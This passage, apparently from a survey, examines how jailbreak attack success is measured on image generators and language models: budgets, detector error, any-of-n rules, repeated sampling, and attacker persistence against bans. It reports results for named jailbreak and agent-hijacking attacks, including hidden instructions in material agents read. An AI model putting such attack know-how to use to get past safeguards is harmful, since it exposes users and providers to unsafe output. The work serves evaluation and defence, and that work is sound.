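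*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its original paper instead of giving all attacks the same budget. A common budget could change how a method works, for example by limiting rewriting to a single search. The benchmark also plots success against token use. Its success rates are useful for checking published claims but don't show which attack is better for the same effort.

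#### Adaptive search and earlier tries

Even with the same number of attempts, an adaptive attack may have an advantage over plain redraws. Every plain redraw has the same chance of success, but an adaptive attack uses earlier results to choose each new prompt, so its chance may rise in later attempts. This advantage is legitimate because the attack is designed to learn from failure. Comparing it with the same number of plain redraws shows how much that learning raises the success rate.

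Information from other goals is harder to account for. Some attacks first train on many goals or, like ICER, reuse prompts that succeeded on earlier goals. A budget per goal leaves out that earlier work unless the tester adds it, and the amount added per goal then depends on how many goals the work is divided among.

### Matched budgets on image generators

No comparison of attacks on image generators from 2025 or 2026 appears to give each attack the same number of images in both the search and the final scoring. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It compares its attack, RPG-RT, with six others and scores each on 30 images per goal, without fixing the seed. It reports both the share of images that were unsafe and the share of goals with at least one unsafe image among the 30.

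The attacks were therefore scored the same way, but they used different numbers of queries in their searches. For each new goal, SneakyPrompt used 50 queries to the generator, the two versions of P4D used 60 and FLIRT used 1,000. RPG-RT used 9,000 queries for training and none for a new goal afterwards. The other attacks' query totals correspond to 30 goals, so RPG-RT's training probably took about 300 queries per goal. Cao and colleagues give no query counts for MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell.

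Against a filter that blocks listed words, 81.0% of RPG-RT's images were unsafe, compared with 34.6% for FLIRT and 29.3% for SneakyPrompt. A larger search might explain RPG-RT's lead over SneakyPrompt, but probably not its lead over FLIRT, which apparently used more queries than RPG-RT. The FLIRT comparison is weaker in another way, because all of FLIRT's any-of-30 rates are multiples of 1/19, which suggests that Cao and colleagues tested it on 19 goals instead of the full 95.

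The trained RPG-RT was also tested on 94 new goals without further search, while the other attacks searched again for each goal. On Stable Diffusion 3, RPG-RT still had the highest success rate, at 96.8% compared with 57.3% for the next-best attack. Against the SLD-strong defence, it was nearly equal to Ring-A-Bell, at 69.5% compared with 69.2%. If the 9,000 training queries are counted towards these new goals, RPG-RT used about 96 queries per goal. With 1,000 goals, that figure would fall below ten.

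Comparisons with matched budgets can also fail to distinguish between attacks when the budget is so large that nearly all of them succeed. In the any-of-30 figures against the defence SafeGen, FLIRT and RPG-RT both reached 100% of their goals, although 20.9% of FLIRT's images were unsafe compared with 55.1% of RPG-RT's. Three other attacks reached more than 93% of their goals.

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, did match the number of calls to the target model, at about 5,000 each for RPG-RT and their own attack, RISE. But they used this comparison to measure how varied the prompts were, not to compare success rates. They point out that their success rates on DALL·E 3 have different units. With the same AI judge, 1.7% of RPG-RT's images succeeded after they improved its training, while 24.4% of RISE's prompts succeeded under an any-of-3 rule.

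RISE's any-of-3 rate of 24.4% means that at least 8.1% of its images succeeded, since an any-of-3 rate is at most three times the share of successful images. That is almost five times RPG-RT's share, so the any-of-3 rule alone can't explain RISE's lead. However, the 24.4% comes from a final phase of 1,500 calls, after RISE had used 2,500 calls to find its best strategies. In that earlier phase, 11.8% of prompts succeeded, or at least 3.9% of images, which is a little over twice RPG-RT's share.

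Other image papers show how much the search can differ between attacks. *JANUS* (2026) reports average running times per success for six attacks, from 54 seconds for PGJ to 1,551 seconds for MMA-Diffusion. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) converts its own search rounds into generated images, at ten candidates per round. It leaves the cost column blank for a rival attack with access to the model's internals, because that attack's optimisation steps are not comparable with search rounds.

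## How detector mistakes add up under these rules

The calculations so far assume that the detector labels every image correctly, but real detectors flag some safe images and miss some unsafe ones. A false alarm counts as a success under these rules, so each extra image adds another chance of recording a false success.

### Mistakes on a single output

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe images that a detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of safe images that it flags. If α is the true share of unsafe images, the expected success rate for single images is

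**TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).**

Suppose a detector flags 80% of unsafe images and 5% of safe ones. If 10% of the images are unsafe, it correctly flags 8% of all images and wrongly flags 4.5%, so the reported rate is 12.5%. If only 1% are unsafe, the reported rate is 5.75%, most of it false alarms. At a true rate of 20%, false alarms and missed unsafe images cancel out. Above that, the reported rate is too low. For example, a true rate of 50% is reported as 42.5%.

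A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate, α, as (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of AI judges that label language-model responses, uses a simpler correction: it multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful. In the example with 10% unsafe images, precision is 64% and the corrected rate is 8%, which is too low because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed.

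A detector's overall accuracy doesn't determine how far its mistakes shift the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful responses half the time. A judge is right about 80% of the responses from both, yet it reports success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses (the TPR) and 16% of its harmless ones (the FPR), compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

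A comparison can be unfair even when it uses the same detector throughout, because the detector can make more mistakes on one method's images than on another's. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* sensibly applies one detector and one threshold to every method within a table, but this doesn't rule out the problem. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that NudeNet often misses nudity in low-quality images, so a defence that damages the pictures could look safer than it is. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* similarly warns that a defence can get a low flag rate simply because its images have collapsed.

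### False alarms over several images

Suppose every image from an attack is safe, and the detector flags each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The k-of-n formula then gives a false success 18.5% of the time under any-of-4 and 64% of the time under any-of-20. Even a very good detector has this problem given enough outputs. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% false-alarm rate over 50 chances per goal would produce a success rate of 39.5% with no real successes.

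Requiring two flagged images out of four cuts the 18.5% to 1.4%. This drop is the best argument for setting k above 1. A prompt that reliably produces unsafe images will usually still meet the stricter rule, while two independent false alarms on the same prompt are rare.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* supports this with 6,642 human labels of language-model responses. It found that results became more reliable when testers collected several flagged responses per goal, and that Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 attempts, benefited disproportionately from false alarms. It also found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged. This excluded easy refusals and any harmful responses that judge had failed to flag, so the average doesn't apply to ordinary responses.

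The stricter rule also misses real successes. If exactly one of a prompt's four images is unsafe, and the detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the any-of-4 rule counts the prompt 83% of the time. The 2-of-4 rule counts it only 12% of the time, and in most of those cases the detector has flagged both the unsafe image and a safe one. If all four images are unsafe, the 2-of-4 rule counts the prompt 97% of the time, but this falls to 54% with a detector that finds only 41% of unsafe images.

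#### When the same mistake repeats

Images from one prompt tend to look alike, so a detector may make the same mistake on several of them. Kharlapenko and colleagues mention images of a red liquid that resembles blood, where the surroundings suggest a harmless explanation. If the prompt describes such a scene, a new seed will probably produce another such image.

The table shows three ways for a detector to have an average false-alarm rate of 5% when every image is safe.

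| Where the false alarms fall | Any of 4 | Any of 20 | At least 2 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of images from every prompt | 18.5% | 64.2% | 1.4% |
| Half the images from a tenth of the prompts | 9.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| All images from a twentieth of the prompts | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In the second row, false alarms accumulate much less under any-of-n, but 2-of-4 also removes few of them. In the third row, the choice of k makes no difference. A tester therefore can't work out the benefit of a higher k from an error rate measured on unrelated images, and needs human labels for several images from each prompt.

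### What is known about detectors' error rates

Q16 and MHSC (the multi-headed safety classifier) cover more than nudity, unlike NudeNet. Both use CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers that can be compared. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), Q16 compares an image with two learned reference points, one for acceptable images and one for unacceptable ones, and classifies it by the closer point. MHSC was trained on only 800 labelled images from generators. Vision-language judges are general AI models that receive an image and written instructions.

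*JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues, tested detectors on 11,439 human-labelled images from ten generators. The first two columns of figures below are its results. The other columns apply the k-of-n formula to those results, assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Detector | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged | Four safe images: any flagged | Four safe images: at least 2 flagged | Four unsafe images: at least 2 flagged |
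|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 23.1% | 2.2% | 54.1% |
| MHSC | 53.5% | 4.2% | 15.7% | 1.0% | 73.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 15.3% | 0.9% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Microsoft Azure moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 20.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% | under 0.01% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o, a vision-language model, is the only one of these detectors for which a 2-of-4 rule would remove most false alarms while adding almost no misses. The two commercial moderation services already raise few false alarms, so a higher k would mainly add to their many misses. The measured false-alarm rates probably understate the rates in attack research, because the safe images came from prompts chosen for being harmless. Images from failed attacks are often close to the forbidden content and harder to judge.

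Jin and colleagues did not include NudeNet in this test. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that NudeNet flagged 56.9% of the generated images that contained nudity, while Q16 flagged only 5.8%. The published accuracy figures imply false-alarm rates of about 0.24% for NudeNet and 0.76% for Q16.

Results from other tests of NudeNet vary widely. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, it missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of unsafe images. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested it on nudity from four commercial generators, whose safeguards block most obvious cases. It found only 5% to 24% of the images that people had labelled as explicit. So its detection rate can be anywhere from 5% to over 95%, and a tester can't safely assume that a rate reported for one generator applies to another.

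Q16's results vary as much with the kind of content. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that it detected 94.8% of terrifying images but only 10.5% of explicit pornography. A detector built for sexual images found 97.8% of the pornography and 1.9% of the terrifying images. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.0% over 14 categories when given general definitions, and 91.8% when given a description of the risky elements to look for in each image. Such descriptions might also lead a model to report those elements in images that don't contain them, but the test appears to contain only risky images, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

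Some papers report only how often a detector agrees with people. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with people on 59.0% of 400 generated images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a moderation service on 89.2%. These figures are hard to use here because they combine the two error rates. If 90% of the images were safe, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with people 90% of the time.

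#### Evidence from attack outputs

Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images from real attack runs, which makes their results more relevant to attack research. They also wrote strict criteria for the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and adjusted them in response to its mistakes. On 433 DALL·E 3 images covering violence, self-injury, suicide and hate, Gemini still found only 69% of the 88 explicit violations, and only 49% of the images it flagged were explicit violations. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 18%. If the mistakes were independent, an any-of-3 rule would raise that rate to 45%.

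Many of these false alarms may be borderline images, which Kharlapenko and colleagues counted as safe. Their annotators also often disagreed about these categories, with agreement scores of 0.24 to 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity. For their main results, Kharlapenko and colleagues counted only successes that people had confirmed.

They also rescored a run of RPG-RT, the attack by Cao and colleagues, on DALL·E 3. The run had 33 prompts with 30 images each. Under NudeNet, 17 of the 33 prompts succeeded (52%), but the Gemini judge accepted only three of the 990 images (0.3%). The first percentage is a share of prompts and the second a share of images, but three images can belong to at most three prompts, so the judge's success rate by prompt is at most 9%.

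Gemini found 70% of the real violations in the DALL·E 3 nudity test, so it probably missed a few here too, but those misses can't account for most of the gap. If a prompt counted when NudeNet flagged any of its 30 images, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% per image would have produced the 52% even if every image was safe. That rate is about ten times the one implied by *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, but it is plausible for images that an attack had steered towards what NudeNet flags.

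### Choosing an output with the detector that judges it

A tester who generates ten images and keeps the one with the highest unsafe score is more likely to keep an image the detector has wrongly flagged than a tester who picks one at random. Suppose a tester generates ten images for each of 80 goals, all the images are safe, and the detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each image, independently of the others. For about 32 of the 80 goals, the highest-scoring image will be above the detector's threshold for unsafe images. Running the same detector on those images again will flag all 32, because it gives the same image the same score. A second detector with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would flag only one or two of them.

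The second detector helps only if its mistakes differ from the first's. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Generation Exploitation trained its scoring model in the same way as its judge, on data from the same source, so the two may well share mistakes. Q16 and MHSC could have the same problem because both rely on CLIP.

Training an attack or a defence against a detector has a stronger effect than selection, because training repeatedly adjusts it towards outputs that get the desired score. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two other attacks with their original detectors, then rescored them with the Gemini judge. One attack's success rate fell from 100% under its original detector to 0% under the Gemini judge. The other's successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to five.

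The bias is in the opposite direction for defences, because a defence trained to avoid a detector's flags may learn to produce unsafe images that the detector misses. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator with scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, then repeats the evaluation with Q16, which was not used in training. The methods ranked the same under Q16. This is useful evidence, but it is weaker for nudity than for other content because Q16 finds so few nude images.

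*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses NudeNet to steer the generator and acknowledges that also evaluating with NudeNet is circular, so it adds two vision-language judges, LLaVA and GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused to score some images, and the paper counts every refusal as unsafe. This is cautious when testing a defence, but when testing an attack it would add a false alarm whenever GPT-4o refused to score a safe image.

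### One hundred responses to each request

An October 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the judge matters when there are many attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests to the language model Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each with the same wording, at their software's default temperature of 0.8. A request counted as successful if at least one of its 100 responses passed the judge.

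| Judge | Requests counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | about 42% |

With one response per request, all three automatic judges had given 0%.

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without such a phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent. If only 5% of responses lacked a refusal phrase, independently and at random, a test of this size would still reach 100% about three times in four.

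The stricter judge's 50% is more credible, but with so many attempts, small judging errors could inflate it too. If Qwen3 judged all 100 responses to each request, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per response would be enough to produce 50% with no harmful responses. That is unlikely, because the manual reviewer largely agreed with Qwen3's verdicts on the requests it had counted, although the reviewer had no formal criteria.

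The 50% could also be too low. Nguyen and colleagues' description suggests that the fine-tuned classifier's scoring model selected one response per request for the final judgement. If so, Qwen3 did not judge the other 99 responses to each request, some of which might have been harmful.

The choice of judge affected the results for attacks as well as for repeats. In the main test, which covered 150 combinations of request and model, attacks that translated requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. They ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. In 31 of 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues inspected, the model had only translated the request back into English. But the classifier was stricter than Qwen3 on the template attack DeepInception, counting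 no successes out of 150 compared with Qwen3's 56.

### Requiring every verdict to agree

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) proposed a metric at the opposite extreme from any-of-n. Consistency for Attack Success (CAS) counts a prompt as a success only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". They tested four attacks on five open language models, with two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges.

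Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. The PAIR attack's success rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. When the judge's temperature was set to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, raising k did not lower the success rate.

If each verdict had concerned a new response from the target model, some prompts should have failed on later responses even with a deterministic judge. The flat curve therefore suggests that the judge was reassessing the same response each time. If so, the fall of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge changed its verdict, not how reliably the attack worked.

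Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success and recommend a k above 5 for unbiased estimates, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose a judge has a 95% chance of being right on each response, its mistakes are independent, and half of the responses are truly harmful.

| Verdicts that must all be "harmful" | Harmful responses counted | Harmless responses counted | Reported rate (true rate 50%) |
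|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 0.25% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 77.4% | under 0.001% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 59.9% | practically 0% | 29.9% |

In this example, requiring two positive verdicts removes nearly all the false alarms. Each further verdict required mostly discards real successes, and requiring ten makes the reported rate 20 points too low. The rate based on a single verdict happens to be unbiased here.

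Their own illustration has the same difficulty. Of ten responses, seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with a 50% chance of being judged harmful on each check. The all-of-10 rule requires ten "harmful" verdicts, which in effect treats the borderline responses as safe and gives a success rate of almost exactly 70%. That is correct if the three borderline responses are harmless, but if they are harmful, the true rate is 100%.

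In an appendix, Monteuuis and colleagues show that as k grows, the metric approaches the share of prompts whose chance of success is exactly 100%. That is a reasonable thing to measure for someone who wants to know which prompts never fail, but it is not the ordinary success rate with the bias removed. The effect of the judge's temperature also suggests that the metric understates success. At k = 10, the attack Crescendo had a success rate of 86% with a deterministic judge and 32% with the judge's temperature set to 1.0. A more erratic judge should not make an attack look 54 points weaker, though without human labels there is no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

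The size of these effects is also uncertain. The main text refers to a test set of ten prompts, while the appendix gives 1,000. With five repeats of each attack, there would be either 50 or 5,000 outcomes. The rates quoted here are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 outcomes. A rate of 80% from 50 outcomes has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the rule during the search, accepting an attack prompt only if the judge flagged k responses in a row. Here the rule does test new responses, because each comes from a new random seed. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the final success rate under ten verdicts by 12 to 30 points. The stricter search probably found more dependable prompts. But if the same judge also gave the final verdicts, the search would equally have favoured prompts whose harmless responses the judge consistently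 mistakes for harmful ones.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts would deal with an erratic judge while missing far fewer harmful responses. With the 95% judge, more than 99.9% of harmful responses and almost no harmless ones would get at least six "harmful" verdicts out of ten. Neither rule helps with a mistake that the judge makes every time, because a deterministic judge that wrongly flags a response will flag it all ten times.

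## Whether an any-success rule exaggerates or describes a persistent attacker

Even a perfect detector would not settle researchers' disagreement about whether one unsafe image among many should count as a success. Monteuuis and colleagues call published success rates "systematically inflated", partly because a prompt that worked once may fail on the next try. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes close to the opposite view, saying that counting several attempts may give a more realistic estimate of the risk where attackers can repeat an attack.

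### The argument from persistence

The argument for an any-success rule is plausible at each step, but no step holds in every case. An attacker who gets a safe image can easily generate another, then pick out the unsafe one and discard the rest. One unsafe image is enough to do harm, and some services return several images per request. On this argument, the danger depends on the chance of getting at least one unsafe image rather than the chance that any particular image is unsafe.

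#### The cost of trying again

CAISI tested attacks on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as handling email, by hiding malicious instructions in the material the agent read. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so about a fifth of the cases seem to have been much harder than the rest. CAISI limits its conclusion to attackers who can retry "without incurring significant costs".

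People retry many times when nothing stops them. In a public competition whose data CAISI helped analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, an average of roughly 600 each. But the organisers had invited these attacks, so participants had little reason to fear losing an account.

On a commercial service, rate limits slow an attacker down and a ban can end the attempt. Suppose each image has a 1% chance of being unsafe and reaching the attacker, and a 5% chance of getting the account banned instead. An attacker who continues until one of these happens has a 1/(1 + 5), or 16.7%, chance of getting an unsafe image before being banned. Without bans, 100 images would give a 63.4% chance of at least one unsafe image. In general, if p is the chance of an unsafe image and b the chance of a ban, the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed p/(p + b), however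 many images they request.

An attacker can get round this by opening more accounts. Five accounts would raise the 16.7% to 59.8%, if the provider doesn't connect them. Providers can make that harder. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the company may ask an organisation to verify itself before it can use the image models. With an open model on the attacker's own computer, there is no account to lose, and the assumption that retrying is easy holds almost completely.

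Studies can also report how much effort an attack takes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of language models, calculates how many queries an attacker should expect to make before the model first complies. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, this number is 1/p, so a 5% chance means 20 attempts on average and a 0.1% chance means 1,000. Readers can then judge whether an attacker would make that many attempts. The calculation covers only the 454 combinations of prompt and model in which the model complied at least once, so it leaves out the cases that would take longest.

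#### Recognising a success

Extra outputs don't help an attacker who can't tell which one to use, because choosing blindly among n outputs gives the same chance of success as generating one. This is a serious objection to an any-success rule for some text, since a novice who receives 100 sets of chemical instructions may have no idea which, if any, is correct.

The difficulty of recognizing a success matters less for pictures, because an attacker who wants a forbidden image can usually see whether it has appeared. A forged photograph that has to convince an expert is an exception. An attacker who wants to sort thousands of images would also need software, which would make mistakes. Generation Exploitation's scoring model reduced that attack's success only slightly in the experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, but a real attacker's software might do worse.

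#### How much harm one image does

An attacker who wants to spread a fake sexual image of a real person needs only one success, because they can copy the image without limit.

Other harms depend on volume. Someone who wants to flood a website with 1,000 different violent images needs about 2,000 tries if half the images are unsafe, and about 100,000 if 1% are. Under an any-of-100 rule, the reported success rates would be nearly 100% and 63%, a much smaller gap than the fifty-fold difference in effort.

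Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works repeatedly is more dangerous than one that succeeded once by luck. This is hard to dispute, especially if the attacker passes the prompt on to people who will try it only once or twice. But an image produced by luck can still be harmful, so their argument supports measuring reliability as well as whether any attempt succeeded.

#### Several images per request

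Mustafa and colleagues use an any-of-four rule on the grounds that people may generate several images from one prompt. That reason fits some current services better than others. OpenAI's developer interface returns one image per request by default, but developers can ask for up to ten. Midjourney returns four images per run, according to *Midjourney V8*, a third-party guide.

An any-of-four rate therefore describes one ordinary run of Midjourney, but four is neither the default nor the maximum number of images per request on OpenAI's interface. The number of images per request is also a poor measure of persistence, because a user can send the same request again.

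### People who are not attacking

Many people who see an unsafe image never asked for one. For them, the relevant figure is how often a single image from an ordinary prompt is unsafe, and an any-of-20 rate is a poor measure of that.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) tested the image generator Stable Diffusion with short prompts consisting of a country's name and the word "body", generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. Someone who typed the Japanese version once, perhaps looking for a medical diagram, would probably have got a nude picture. An any-of-100 rule would have put most countries at or near 100% and hidden the bias the experiment was meant to expose.

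Rates for plainly harmless prompts are far lower. *InGuard* (2026) generated one image per prompt with five recent generators and had an AI judge label them. The judge flagged 0.03% to 3.20% of the images for prompts outside the risky categories, depending on the category and generator, compared with 30.5% to 76.9% for pornographic prompts. Some of the flags on prompts outside the risky categories may be false alarms, since the paper did not measure the judge's error rate on those prompts.

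Measuring accidental exposure requires prompts from ordinary use, not just a switch to a single-sample rate. A test that uses forbidden goals measures what happens when people ask for forbidden things, whichever way the tester counts. Even with ordinary prompts, the single-sample rate isn't always the right one. If a service shows four images at once, the chance that a user sees an unsafe one is the any-of-four rate on those prompts.

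### Three meanings of "inflated"

An any-of-n figure is almost always higher than the figure another rule would give, as the two measures used by Xue and colleagues showed. This may be all that people mean when they call it inflated. But a higher figure can still be accurate, just as a forecast can correctly give a higher chance of rain for this week than for tomorrow.

A more serious charge is that the figure misstates the quantity it is named for. Monteuuis and colleagues open their paper with such a complaint, about an attack that has a reported success rate of 80% but produced a prompt that works in only five of ten attempts. Both numbers can be correct, because the attack can reach 80% of its goals with prompts that each work half the time. But the name "attack success rate" can easily mislead readers into thinking that a prompt works four times in five.

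A figure labelled "share of goals with at least one unsafe image in 20" avoids this if the 20 images were sampled separately and the detector classified them correctly. If many of the counted successes were false alarms, the figure is too high even for what its label describes.

"Inflated" can also mean that the figure misleads in a comparison. A correct any-of-20 rate is misleading when compared with another attack's single-sample rate, because the first attack had 20 chances to succeed and the second had one.

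A comparison can mislead even when budgets are equal and labels are clear. The defence SAeUron lowered the share of unsafe images but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one. A company that mainly wanted to protect people who generate one image at a time would draw the wrong conclusion from the prompt-level figures, even though every prompt got ten images.

A clearly labelled any-of-n success rate is not an exaggeration if the measurement behind it is sound, even though it is higher than some other figures. It becomes misleading when someone compares it with a different quantity or uses it to answer a question about single images.

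### Two systems with the same any-of-20 rate

Suppose two image generators are tested on the same 100 goals, with 20 images per goal. The first produces an unsafe image every time for 64 of the goals and never for the other 36. The second has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe image on each try, whatever the goal. If an attack counts as successful when any of the 20 images is unsafe, both generators have a success rate of about 64%.

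*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures that help to tell such systems apart: the highest chance of failure for any single prompt, the share of prompts whose chance of failure exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when a system gives one output for each of many prompts. The table applies them to the two imagined systems, with a threshold of 50%.

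| Measure | Patchy system | Leaky system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that are unsafe | 64% | 5% |
| Any of 4 | 64% | 18.5% |
| Any of 20 | 64% | 64.2% |
| Any of 100 | 64% | 99.4% |
| Highest chance per image for any goal | 100% | 5% |
| Goals with more than a 50% chance per image | 64% | 0% |
| At least one unsafe image from one try at every goal | 100% | 99.4% |

For a determined attacker with one particular goal, the better target depends on how many images they can generate. With fewer than 20, the patchy system is more likely to produce what they want. With 100, the leaky system almost certainly will, while 36 goals will still fail on the patchy system unless the attacker finds a different prompt.

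Bans can reverse this. If each image from the leaky system also carries a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding on that system is 50%, below the patchy system's 64%. Limiting people to four images per goal would have a similar effect, cutting the leaky system's rate from 64.2% to 18.5% and leaving the patchy system's rate unchanged.

If ordinary users sent prompts like those in the test, they would see unsafe images almost 13 times as often with the patchy system as with the leaky one. Most of them don't send such prompts, though. The leaky system would be worse for them if 5% of its birthday card images were also unsafe while the patchy system failed only on explicit requests. All 100 goals in the test were forbidden ones, so the results can't show which system is worse for ordinary users.

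A regulator would probably want the patchy system fixed first. It produces more unsafe images for the same requests, and its failures are easy to deal with because one image per goal finds all 64 and the developer can check each repair by rerunning the prompt. The same test on the leaky system would find about five failures, and a repeat would probably find a different five. But if the goals include one for which even a single image is unacceptable, the leaky system is worse, because someone who keeps trying can get an unsafe image for any goal.

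Real systems fall between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues compared two language-model defences, and found that LlamaGuard was closer to the patchy system and SAGE was closer to the leaky one.

### When a low rate hides frequent failure

For a developer deciding whether a model is ready for release, a stricter rule can be more dangerous than an any-success rule, though critics of any-success rules sometimes write as if it were safer.

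Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five language models without any attack. For each request, they first took one response made up of the model's most likely words, then drew 10,000 random responses.

| Model | Harmful with one response | At least one harmful in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
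| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look safe in the first column, but their results differ widely in the second. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are level with one response but ten points apart in the second column.

With 10,000 responses per request, a false-alarm rate of about one in 7,400 would be enough to produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B with no harmful responses at all. That explanation is less likely given that the same judge counted only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. False alarms could account for the 74% only if they were several times as common on Llama's responses. Part of the rise may also come from the switch to random sampling, since the single responses weren't randomly sampled.

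Few developers can generate 10,000 responses per request, so Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a shortcut. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful responses more common, then correct for the change by counting each harmful response as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the original model's probability of giving response x and q(x) is the altered model's. The average over all responses estimates the original model's chance of giving a harmful response. They report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

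Small tests usually can't find such rare failures directly. If a prompt has a 13.9% chance of giving an unsafe image, 20 images will all be safe 5% of the time, so 20 safe images are weak evidence that the chance is below 13.9%. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt, which helps with borderline prompts, but three samples would catch a failure that has a 1% chance per sample only 3% of the time.

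A public service can handle so many queries that even rare failures happen regularly. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none. A developer planning how many reports to handle needs the expected number, which is the single-sample rate multiplied by the number of queries, while a developer who has promised that a certain kind of output will never appear needs the probability of at least one.

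In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, a model answered none of 50 harmful requests at the first attempt but about half of them within 100 attempts. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, and they want safety claims to cover the risk of failure over repeated use. They do not settle how much of the increase is real, since drawing more responses also produces more incoherent ones that a judge can wrongly count as successes.

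The all-of-k rule is the easiest to misuse in a developer's favour. A prompt that gives an unsafe image half the time will give ten unsafe images out of ten only about once in 1,000 tests. Under an all-of-10 rule, a developer could therefore report a success rate near zero, even though nearly everyone who tried that prompt ten times would get at least one unsafe image.

### Matching the rule to the question

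Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a tester should start from a threat model, a definition of what counts as a success, which goals matter and what the attacker can do. The attacker's resources then determine the rule. If the service bans people after about ten refused requests, any-of-10 is a reasonable choice for those requests, but any-of-1,000 is not. An open model has no such limit, so the tester has to choose n based on how much computing time an attacker would use.

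A tester who keeps the label for each image can use the same images to answer several questions, but studying ordinary users also requires ordinary prompts.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often do people who aren't attacking the system see an unsafe image? | Single-sample rate on ordinary prompts, or any-of-n if the service shows n images at once |
| Can an attacker with n tries get what they want? | Any-of-n |
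| How much work is it to produce unsafe images in large numbers? | Single-sample rate for each goal |
| Will a successful prompt work for other people? | Share of unsafe images when the tester runs that prompt again |
| Can the safeguard fail at all for this goal? | One confirmed unsafe image |

Answering the last question doesn't require a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such a test as an existence proof, in which a single confirmed example establishes that the failure is possible, however many tries it took. The number of tries matters only for a claim about how often the failure happens.

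## How to report results so that others can compare them

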